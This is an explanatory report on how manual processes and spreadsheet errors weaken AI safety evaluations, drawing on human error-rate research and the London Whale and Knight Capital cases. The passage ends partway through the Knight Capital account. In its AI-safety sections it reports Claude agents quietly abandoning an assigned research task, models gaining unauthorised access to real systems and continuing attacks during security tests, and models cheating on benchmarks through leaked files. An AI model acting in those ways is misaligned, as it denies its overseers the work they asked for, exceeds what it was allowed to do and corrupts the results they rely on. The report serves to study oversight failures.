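# Manual Processes and Spreadsheet Errors as a Failure Point in AI Safety Work

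## What manual processes are and where AI safety work depends on them

A manual process is a sequence of work in which a person must enter, copy, configure, check or pass on something for the result to be right. Updating a payroll by hand each month is one example, and copying a laboratory result into a patient's file is another. Companies that develop advanced AI models also depend on manual processes. Before releasing a model, they test what it can do and how it tends to behave. People set up those tests, read the records, carry results from one team to another and write them up. Software and now AI models do much of the work in between, but at several points the outcome still depends on one person's keystroke or decision.

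A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers use it to decide whether and how to release the model. The evaluation environment is the set of computers, tools, instructions and network settings used in the test. Developers report the results and their safeguards in a system card. They train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program sets tasks and rewards successful attempts. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and safety staff watch it for signs of trouble.

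### Four kinds of failure

People fail at manual work in roughly four ways. The division is a convenience for sorting cases, not an established taxonomy of human error.

A slip in entry or copying happens when someone knows the right action but types, pastes or selects the wrong thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview credited that model with a quotation from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, and the company removed the passage a day later. An omitted step is harder to spot because it leaves no visible error on the page. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that the company omitted such a step by not publishing a discussion of the model's risks when its own safety policy required one.

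A hand-off is the point where work or information passes from one person, team or organisation to another, and it fails when each side believes the other is handling a task. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk report of August 2026, gives an example. Anthropic wanted to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, but they got in, partly because different teams had conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for the filtering. Outsiders had also copied the transcripts before Anthropic tagged them for exclusion, and some filter rules were wrong.

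A person can also perform a check but judge badly because the queue is long. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that by that spring, staff were producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than its review system could vet them, and every flagged task needed a human ruling. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say that the workload caused the dismissals, so the link is plausible but not established.

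Any of these errors can be a silent failure, one that produces no warning and leaves the output looking normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have seen that anything was missing. Staff later read the 62 high-risk conversations that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from deliberate attempts to provoke bad output, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The manual part of this case was a misconfiguration, a setting that differs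 from what the people responsible intended, which applied the flag to the wrong traffic. The logging stopped because of a software flaw that tied it to the same switch.

### What is not a manual error

A software bug can spoil a result even when everyone operating the software does their job correctly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. As far as the public record shows, nobody mistyped a number, but a recurring bug raises questions about how people handled it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier exposure.

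Bad test design is a separate problem that careful copying cannot fix, because the test runs as planned but measures the wrong thing. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that several of its tests of whether a model can secretly pursue a task put the secret in the model's instructions. This may make the model more likely to mention the secret, which would make the tests harder than the real situation they represent.

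Finally, the model itself may misbehave. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a group of Claude agents assigned to find training data that looks harmless but produces bad behaviour. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques, and others followed. The refusal went unnoticed for three days because their automated scores still looked normal and no one had opened the notebook.

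Real incidents tend to mix these causes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It found that someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open, that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, and that the models had acted recklessly. Correcting the set-up might not have removed the recklessness. When Anthropic later edited the transcript of one of that summer's incidents to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still continued attacking.

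### One test result, from set-up to publication

An invented example shows where people are involved. A team wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. It gives the model 40 practice tasks, and the model solves 12. Developers publish little about the internal tools they use to pass a result from one person to the next, so the steps described here are an illustration based on system cards and similar documents. Even basic facts are hard to get. After the July incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar had to ask Anthropic a second time whether anyone had collected the network logs of its evaluation environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

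Someone first **configures** the test by choosing which version of the model to use, which tools and internet access to give it, and whether to include safeguards. Even the versions can be mixed up. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model, including one without safeguards, and gave its expert testers an earlier snapshot because their work took longer. A wrong choice can change the result a great deal without producing an error message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated test in which an experimental scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools, more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard one. A team that loaded the weaker scaffold by mistake would get a score less than half as high that still looked normal.

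A person starts the runs, watches for crashes and decides what to repeat. Suppose the servers for six of the 40 tasks were offline. The model fails those six, and the record lists them as failures instead of broken tests. If the model passes 12 of the 34 working tasks, its success rate on them is 35%, but the team sees 12 of 40, or 30%. Broken tasks may do more harm than distorting the success rate. Agents that meet a target that doesn't work often look for some other way to finish, which can take them outside the test, so Anthropic now wants outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable.

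**Scoring** depends on people to write the grading rules, set the cut-offs and read a sample of transcripts. If a model gets 12 answers right but found two of them in a leaked file, its score should be 10, but it stays at 12 unless a person or a program catches the cheating. After publishing its results for Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector on the results from BrowseComp, a web-research test. It found three more illegitimate solutions and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This was a small error, made by software rather than a person.

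People still set thresholds and check results by hand even where models do the grading. At NIST, the US standards agency, reviewer models give a confidence score from 1 to 10 to each problem they detect in a transcript. In one set of published results, only detections averaging 5 or more counted, a cutoff that someone had to choose. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that did the scoring and monitoring, and saw few important misses.

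**Summarising.** Somebody now copies "12 of 40" into a table, a slide and a paragraph. An old or misplaced figure can go unnoticed because it looks as plausible as the right one. Besides the misattributed quotation, Anthropic had to correct findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a score on a test of image understanding from 70.7% to 70.6%. The changelog gives no cause, so calling that a copying error is a guess. None of these corrections looks large enough to alter a decision about release, but a changelog includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

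Time pressure makes this stage less reliable. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, and warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Its stated worry was that a misaligned model could influence its own tests. An unintentional mistake by the model would also affect the results if a hurried person approved it.

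**Deciding.** The summary passes through several hands before anyone decides on release. Anthropic says that for Opus 4.6, three specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. By then, the people deciding are reading a sentence about the 40 tasks, not the transcripts. If the note about six offline servers was dropped two hand-offs earlier, they couldn't tell from that sentence that anything was missing.

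Some decisions also rest on judgements that nobody can recompute. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its models could automate research, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for them. Errors can also surface late, as when Anthropic found oversights near the end of its Mythos Preview evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

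**Reporting.** Staff then describe the test in a system card or a regulatory filing, choosing what to include and stating the conditions, all to a deadline. The silent failure here is a wrong or missing condition, which a reader has almost no way to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first reported a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for one test, and the company corrected this to an unlimited budget six days later. More often the detail is missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards and found all of them weaker on two items: examples of the test material, and a detailed list of the conditions under which the developer drew out the model's best performance. A reader who sees "30%" therefore can't tell whether six servers were down. *AI companies' eval reports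 mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that no accountability mechanism exists to show that developers run and interpret their tests well.

### What counts as evidence

The most direct evidence of manual error in AI safety work comes from developers' own disclosures, which are few. Most come from Anthropic, which chose what to reveal. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, although OpenAI released a technical report on its own incident later that month. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, but had not expected the company to admit them. He found this somewhat reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. The long list of Anthropic cases thus partly reflects its candour, so a shorter list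 for another developer is not evidence of better work.

Finance, public health and academic research have a much fuller record of manual errors, including measured rates at which people make errors and miss them when checking. That record shows what careful, trained people get wrong, but the rate at an AI developer can only be inferred from it. The inference is fairly safe where the work is the same, such as copying a percentage into a table, but much weaker for tasks with no close counterpart elsewhere, such as judging whether a model's chain of thought looks suspicious.

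Concerns about spreadsheets rest entirely on inference, because there is no known public case of a spreadsheet error in an AI developer's safety work. Such errors may well have happened, given how little developers publish about the tools they use. The flag that disabled the biological filters and the code that exposed the chain of thought were not spreadsheet errors.

The most general admission on record comes from Anthropic's risk update of 7 April 2026, which said of the company's work on Mythos Preview that "we identified errors in our training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes". Anthropic did not believe that the errors posed "significant safety risks for a model at this capability level", but it added that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The statement does not sort the errors by cause, so it doesn't show how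 many were manual. Anthropic also judged their seriousness itself, and it has since revised a similar judgment. In August it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the February assessment had left out the contractor platforms. The Next Web quotes the company as saying that finding this gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

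## How often people make errors in manual work, and how often they catch them

Spreadsheets are convenient for measuring human error because a researcher can give people a problem with a known answer and count the cells they get wrong. In one such experiment, students used a written description of a company that made microwave slow cookers to build a two-year forecast of its income. Researchers normally count an error only in the cell where it starts, not in later cells that inherit it. The cell error rate is the share of cells with an error of their own.

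Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii reviewed 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. The average cell error rate was 3.9% (*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, 2016).

Programmers make errors about as often as people building spreadsheets in laboratory studies. In four large collections of code inspections from industry, the share of lines with an error ranged from 1.9%, in more than 6,000 inspections, to 3.7%, in 2.5 million lines at AT&T. The comparison is rough, since writing a line of code and filling in a cell are different amounts of work. It also somewhat understates the programmers' error rate, because Panko reports that code inspections usually find only 60% to 80% of errors, whereas the laboratory researchers could find all of them. Correcting for that would put the programmers' rate between about 2.4% and 6.2%.

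Panko sees this as part of a general pattern in which people doing simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing or calculating, get 1% to 5% of their actions wrong. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) gives an error rate of about one in 200 for the simpler act of flipping a switch.

Few of the laboratory errors are typing mistakes. In one experiment, 45% were errors of logic, 31% omissions and 23% mechanical slips, such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell. In another, 53% were omissions, mainly because the problem gave the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day in quick succession and people left one out. The 3.9% rate therefore mostly reflects mistakes in working out what to enter, and is a poor guide to how often people miscopy a finished number.

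### Errors in working spreadsheets

Panko also cites intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were actually using. The inspectors, most of them commercial auditors, found errors in 94%.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how often people make and catch spreadsheet errors. They warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets. In the laboratory, one person builds a small spreadsheet quickly and rarely uses it again. A working spreadsheet is usually larger, and a team builds it over a long period and keeps using it, so people have more chances to add errors and to find them.

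Their review also criticizes an earlier version of Panko's field average, which gave the same 94% and a cell error rate of 5.2%. Three of its seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little indication of what counted as an error. Thirty of the spreadsheets came from a single consultancy, whose auditors had raised "issues", which were not necessarily errors, with 6.9% of the distinct formulas in first drafts. The developers then revised those drafts six times on average, so the 6.9% doesn't describe spreadsheets in use.

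The error rate a study finds can depend heavily on how it defines an error. When Britain's tax authority checked 273 small-business spreadsheets and counted only errors big enough to require more tax, it found them in 11%, according to the table in Panko's earlier paper.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe their audits of 50 working spreadsheets in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*. Some spreadsheets came from organisations such as a bank and a college, and others came from the web. The auditors were students or recent graduates in business or engineering, with about ten hours of training. They ran two software tools on each workbook, one of which mapped where a formula broke the pattern of its neighbours. They followed up anything suspicious, then read the remaining formulas and changed some inputs to see what happened. Each audit took 3.25 hours on average, and the auditors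 could not question the people who had built the spreadsheet.

Of the 50 spreadsheets examined, 47 contained errors, which affected 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells. In 43% of the faulty cells, the error was a number typed directly into a formula, which is risky but may still give the right answer. Excluding those cells, the error rate is about 1%.

The Dartmouth rate is arguably too low, and is best read as the rate of errors a trained outsider can find in an afternoon. Panko points out that commercial inspections take about one person-week per spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, add that auditors who never speak to a spreadsheet's builder may miss errors in the reasoning behind a formula.

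In a second Dartmouth study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspicious cell with the person who built the spreadsheet. Only 117 of the 381 issues they raised (31%) turned out to be errors. If the same share of the consultancy's issues were errors, its 6.9% would fall to about 2%.

The team then corrected each error and measured the change in the result it considered most important among those the error affected. Forty-seven of the 117 errors had no effect on the result, often because the wrong cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Nineteen, or 16%, changed the result by at least 10%. Four of those changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error in dollar terms exceeded $100 million.

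The number of errors varied widely between organisations. Five spreadsheets from a small consulting firm had none, while one spreadsheet elsewhere had 44. People did not seem to take more care when the stakes were higher. The team found a nearly perfect spreadsheet for scheduling nurses and doctors, where a mistake would have had minor consequences, and error-prone ones at a financial firm that used them to calculate tax liabilities in the billions.

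### Typing and copying data

Clinical researchers have measured error rates in simpler work, because trials depend on people transferring patients' data from paper or medical records into a database. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* (Garza and colleagues) pooled results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong. With double entry, in which the data are typed twice and the two versions compared, the rate was 0.14%. Record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's medical record and picks out the relevant facts, had an error rate of 6.57%. Individual results ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields.

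Double entry leaves more errors than simple arithmetic would suggest. Panko recommends it, reasoning that typing errors are probably random, so the same one is unlikely to happen twice. If errors were fully independent, two people would both get a field wrong only about once in 120,000 fields, and would make the same error even less often. The pooled error rate for double entry is about one in 700 fields. The single-entry and double-entry figures come from different studies, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but it would make sense if many of the remaining errors came from something both typists saw, such as an illegible form.

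For AI developers, the difference between data entry and abstraction probably matters more. Copying a benchmark score into a table is close to data entry, but reading a long transcript and recording whether the model cheated is closer to abstraction, where the error rate was more than 20 times as high.

### How small rates add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps and each has the same chance *e* of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that one step goes right is 1 − *e*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

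1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Kind of work | Error rate per step | At least one error in 25 steps | At least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single data entry | 0.29% | 7% | 25% |
| Low end of Panko's range for mental work | 1% | 22% | 63% |
| Laboratory spreadsheet cells | 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 82% | 99.9% |

At an error rate of 3.9% per step, a 100-step job without an error would be rare. But real steps are seldom independent, so the formula is usually too pessimistic. In the Dartmouth audits, Powell and colleagues traced 4,855 faulty cells to 483 separate mistakes, because people copy formulas along with the mistakes in them. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on the tool used to count them. So *n* should be the number of separate things a person had to get right, which can be far below the number of cells.

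Error rates also vary between people. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the average error rate is 1% per step. If everyone makes errors at that rate, the chance of at least one error in a job is 63%. If half the staff never make an error and the other half make one in 2% of steps, the chance falls to 43%, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer jobs.

Many errors are harmless, which lowers the risk further. If only 16% of errors change a result by 10% or more, as Powell and colleagues found, then the chance of at least one such error in 100 steps drops from 98% to 47% at the laboratory rate, and from 63% to 15% at a rate of 1%. These figures are rough. The 16% comes from finished spreadsheets, whose builders may already have fixed the errors that visibly distorted an important result, so a new error could well be more likely to change a result that much. The 10% cutoff is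 also arbitrary. If an AI model scores just below a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards, a much smaller error could change the decision.

### How many errors people find

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet.

People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience searched a spreadsheet containing 15 planted errors. They found 37% overall. Aurigemma and Panko, who give the results for each error, report that participants caught 58% of omitted variables but only 15% of numbers stored as text, and that just 2% of participants noticed a date problem like the Y2K bug.

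Planted errors may differ from those people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko had students inspect spreadsheets that other students had built for the slow-cooker task. The inspectors found 54 of 97 errors, or 56%. They caught 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the idea itself was wrong. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. They may be harder to spot because a formula that correctly carries out a mistaken plan can look normal.

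More inspectors find more errors, but not as many more as one might hope. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of spotting any given error would together find 95%. The teams found fewer because people tend to miss the same errors.

The formula and these figures give a rough estimate of how much inspection helps. At the laboratory error rate, 100 independent steps have a 98% chance of containing at least one error. A single inspector who finds 63% of errors reduces the chance that any remain to about 77%, and a team of three reduces it to about 49%. Both estimates assume that every error is equally easy to find, which the Anderson experiment contradicts, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

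Reviewers also find fewer errors when they work too fast or for too long. For software, Panko recommends inspecting no more than about 100 lines an hour and stopping after roughly an hour. This is consistent with the worry that Anthropic's overloaded reviewers of training tasks miss errors, although nobody has published a detection rate for that kind of review.

Using a spreadsheet doesn't reliably expose its errors. In an experiment by Teo and Tan that Powell and colleagues describe, 70 people built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its assumptions. Only 13 corrected any errors while doing so, and the changes introduced new ones.

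### Confidence and experience

People badly underestimate how likely they are to have made an error. Panko describes an experiment in which students who had built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made at least one. After the class heard this figure, the experimenters asked who thought they were in the 14% without errors, and well over half raised their hands.

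Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch but don't see the ones they miss. Finding three mistakes makes a check feel thorough, but it may equally mean there are more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a result is right.

Experience helps less than people expect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. Panko reports no significant difference in error rates among 102 undergraduates, 26 business students with little spreadsheet experience and 17 business students with at least 250 hours of it. Yet the experienced group got 1.1% of cells wrong, against 2.1% and 2.2% for the other two. With only 17 people in that group, a real halving of the error rate could easily have failed to reach significance.

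In 1983 estimates that Panko reproduces, human-reliability engineers assumed that novices make at most twice as many errors as people with more than six months' practice. Stress has a larger effect in these estimates. Moderately high stress doubles a skilled person's error rate on a step-by-step task, and multiplies it by five on a task that involves diagnosis and keeping track of several things at once. Setting up an AI evaluation against a release deadline seems closer to the second kind of task. When Powell and colleagues asked the builders of flawed spreadsheets what had kept them from doing better, time pressure was the most common answer.

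Knowing the subject seems to matter more for finding errors than knowing the software. In one experiment that Powell and colleagues review, people with accounting expertise found more errors, while people with spreadsheet expertise only found them faster. If this carries over to AI safety work, the best person to check a biology evaluation is someone who knows biology.

### AI models that build and check spreadsheets

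AI models can now do much of this work, and several 2026 tests measure how well. In one of them, *FrontierFinance*, experts graded financial models built by human specialists and by two AI models. The humans averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The humans took 18.3 hours per task, and the AI models took less than one hour. However, six of Opus 4.6's spreadsheets were so flawed that someone would have had to start again, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the humans'.

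Finding other people's errors was harder. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) included 100 tasks in which experts had planted errors in large workbooks, and the AI model had to find and fix them without knowing where they were or what kind to look for. A task counted as a success only if every cell in the finished workbook was right. The best of eight models, again Opus 4.6, succeeded on 12% of the tasks and corrected about 50% of the cells that needed changing. That 50% is not far below the 60% of errors that human inspectors find, though the humans usually had much smaller spreadsheets and only had to point out the errors.

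Errors in the same benchmark were strongly clustered. On tasks that involved building financial models, Opus 4.6 got 90% of the required cells right, and the average task required more than 1,100 cells. Even so, 34% of the workbooks had no errors, when almost none of that size would have been error-free if the errors had been independent.

Newer models do better on calculation but still fail often. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents, meaning models equipped with tools to work through a long job, on 101 tasks that each required building a spreadsheet from scratch. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest. When the researchers also required the workbook to be clear, reusable and easy to audit,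 no agent passed more than 16% of all the tasks. They report no human baseline, so these numbers don't show whether a person would have done better.

Scores also depend heavily on the size of the job. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports a score of 91.25% on the original SpreadsheetBench for an agent built by the software company GRID. The figure is GRID's own, and the benchmark consists mostly of limited edits to small existing spreadsheets.

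The strongest agents rarely make mechanical errors. Among the Claude and GPT agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, 85% of the wrong results came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, and only 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Most human errors are also in the plan. Replacing a person with a model may remove many slips but leave the errors that reviewers find hardest to spot.

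The agents' own checks were often unreliable. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had broken. In one case, the formula counted only cells containing "FAIL", so it left out a check that had crashed and displayed an error code. An overworked reviewer who looked only at the summary cell would not have known that the check had broken.

AI models checked work much better when they had a precise list of what to look for. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade workbooks against 109 defined criteria, such as whether row labels were clear. It missed 3.4% of the violations the researchers had planted, and 11.1% of those that human experts had marked in real workbooks built by AI agents.

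## Finance: wrong formulas, manual updates and missed steps

Individual cases show what happens when someone relies on a wrong number, which error rates from laboratories and audits don't measure. Some of the most closely investigated cases are in finance, because regulators can demand records from a firm that has lost a great deal of money. The public records of two 2012 cases, at JPMorgan Chase and Knight Capital, are detailed enough to trace each manual error to its consequences.

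### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) begins its account with an instruction to shrink that portfolio.

The bank held about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out, and its Chief Investment Office invested the difference, mostly in safe bonds. The office also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio, meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted. The portfolio consisted of contracts that work much like insurance, in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a named company fails to repay its debts. The senior trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

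In December 2011, the bank's leaders told the office to shrink the portfolio ahead of new capital rules. They also wanted the traders to keep costs down and preserve the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. Iksil proposed buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and paying for part of it by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio instead tripled in three months. The net amount of debt it insured rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion.

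Banks limit their traders' risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a given confidence level. A bank whose one-day VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence expects to lose no more than that on 95 days out of 100. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the other five days. VaR rises with volatility, which is how much prices have been moving.

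In January 2012, Iksil's positions pushed the office over its own VaR limit for four consecutive days, and also over the limit for the whole bank. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, and its measured risk immediately appeared to fall by half.

### A risk model run by copy and paste

*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) drew attention to an appendix in the bank's internal task force report that described how the new model worked. A mathematician in London had developed the model. According to the passage reproduced in *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?* (Hern, 2013), it ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one and paste it into the next.

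The bank's Model Review Group noted that this manual process was "error prone", according to Robert Kugel of the research firm ISG, but approved the model anyway. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), a blog post that reprints parts of the task force's report, describes how staff from the investment office pressured the reviewers, contacting them regularly in the last two weeks of January. On 23 January, a trader told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the group had sped up its review as a result, and thought the reviewers might have become more willing to overlook the flaws.

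The developer reported to that trader, and the employee who entered the data each day reported to the developer. So the people who ran the risk measure worked for the side of the business that benefited when it was low. Even honest people tend to check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for.

### Dividing by the sum

To estimate volatility, the model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next. The developer intended to divide the difference between the two rates by their average:

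(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided the difference by their sum:

(new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the difference is 10. The intended formula divides that by the average of the two rates, 105, which gives a change of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum, 210, which gave about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the mistake halved every change calculated this way, whether the rate rose or fell.

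If every measured change is half its true size, the volatility is halved too. In the simplest kind of VaR model, which assumes that price changes follow a bell curve, VaR at 95% confidence is 1.645 times the volatility times the value of the holding. A $100 million holding with a daily volatility of 2% has a VaR of about $3.3 million. With the mistake, the model would show about $1.6 million, which looks just as plausible, so the result would give no sign of the error.

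The effect on JPMorgan's actual VaR is harder to work out. The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much, because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument and changes in the estimated correlations would have offset some of the effect. If a portfolio has two equally volatile, unrelated holdings and the error halves the measured volatility of only one, the portfolio's measured risk falls by about 21%, not 50%. If the two holdings cancel each other out exactly, halving the measured volatility of one raises the measured risk above zero. JPMorgan had bought some protection and sold some, so doubling the reported VaR would not reliably give the true one.

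The formula error accounts for only part of the drop on 30 January, because the new model had other faults that also lowered the figure. Some of the contracts traded so rarely that staff entered the same price for several days in a row, and the model counted the unchanged prices as low volatility. The task force could not establish when the formula error entered the spreadsheet, which suggests that the spreadsheet had no usable audit trail (a record of who changed what, when and why).

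Staff did catch a different spreadsheet error, which kept a $400 million loss out of the VaR for 10 April. People in the bank's investment banking division noticed it first, followed by the developer and the office's own risk staff. They corrected it promptly but treated it as a one-off and didn't investigate further. The Model Review Group found the wrong formula only after the trade had collapsed.

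A proper inquiry on 10 April would have been too late to limit the positions, because the head of the office had stopped the trading on 23 March. But it might have changed what the bank told the public. On 13 April, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors the affair was a "tempest in a teapot", although the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion.

### What the formula cost

Hern put the loss at $9 billion and blamed Excel for part of it. That figure is nearly 50% more than the bank actually lost, and the extent of Excel's role is uncertain.

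The losses came from the trading strategy. The protection that the traders had bought lost value faster than the protection they had sold, and risk spreadsheets did not affect those prices. Most of the loss came after the halt, while the bank was getting out of its positions. Other investors knew how large those positions were and traded against the bank.

The lower VaR removed a warning, because under the old model the office would probably have stayed over its limit, and someone would have had to cut the positions or openly ask for a higher limit. It is uncertain whether a correct VaR would have stopped the trading earlier, since the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures in the same quarter. They did respect one limit, on the estimated effect of a 10% rise in the cost of default protection, and trading stopped the day after they breached it. The spreadsheet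 plausibly helped the positions grow, but any dollar figure for its share of the loss would be a guess.

Misvaluation was a separate problem. Market makers quote one price to buy and another to sell, and many firms value their holdings at the midpoint. As losses mounted, JPMorgan's traders used whichever price looked better for them. Reviewers raised no objection in two internal reviews. After the task force found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith, the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The traders chose these prices deliberately, but there were also mistakes in the checking process. Kugel describes an employee who changed a valuation spreadsheet because internal auditors had asked for clearer documentation. The change, which nobody vetted, introduced material calculation errors.

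The regulators concentrated on oversight. US law requires public companies to have internal controls, which are steps built into their work to prevent or detect errors, that make their accounts reliable. Companies must also see that senior managers pass on important information. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explained these requirements when it announced its case, and faulted JPMorgan on both. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *JPMorgan Chase to Pay $920 Million, Admit Wrongdoing*, the bank's controls had failed to ensure that traders valued the portfolio properly, and senior managers had not told the board's audit committee about severe breakdowns in those controls.

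The second failure concerns disclosure controls, the procedures that get information to the people who decide what a company must publish. A database at NYU lists Rule 13a-15, which requires these controls, among the violations the SEC alleged. The Federal Reserve, in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013), likewise faulted the bank for not properly telling its board and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses that managers had already identified. In both cases, information that some people inside the bank had did not reach the people who needed it.

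JPMorgan admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC $200 million, as announced in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan* (Canellos, 2013). The bank's penalties from five regulators totaled about $1.02 billion.

The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a safety evaluation used to decide whether a model can be released. No public case at an AI developer matches the VaR formula error. But the incentives are similar, because staff who hope to release a model have less reason to recheck a score just below the danger threshold than one just above it.

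### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million after a technician left out one step in a software update. No spreadsheet was involved. This account comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled, but this did no harm while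 the function was unused.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

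Knight's systems produced a warning on the morning of 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01, an internal program sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

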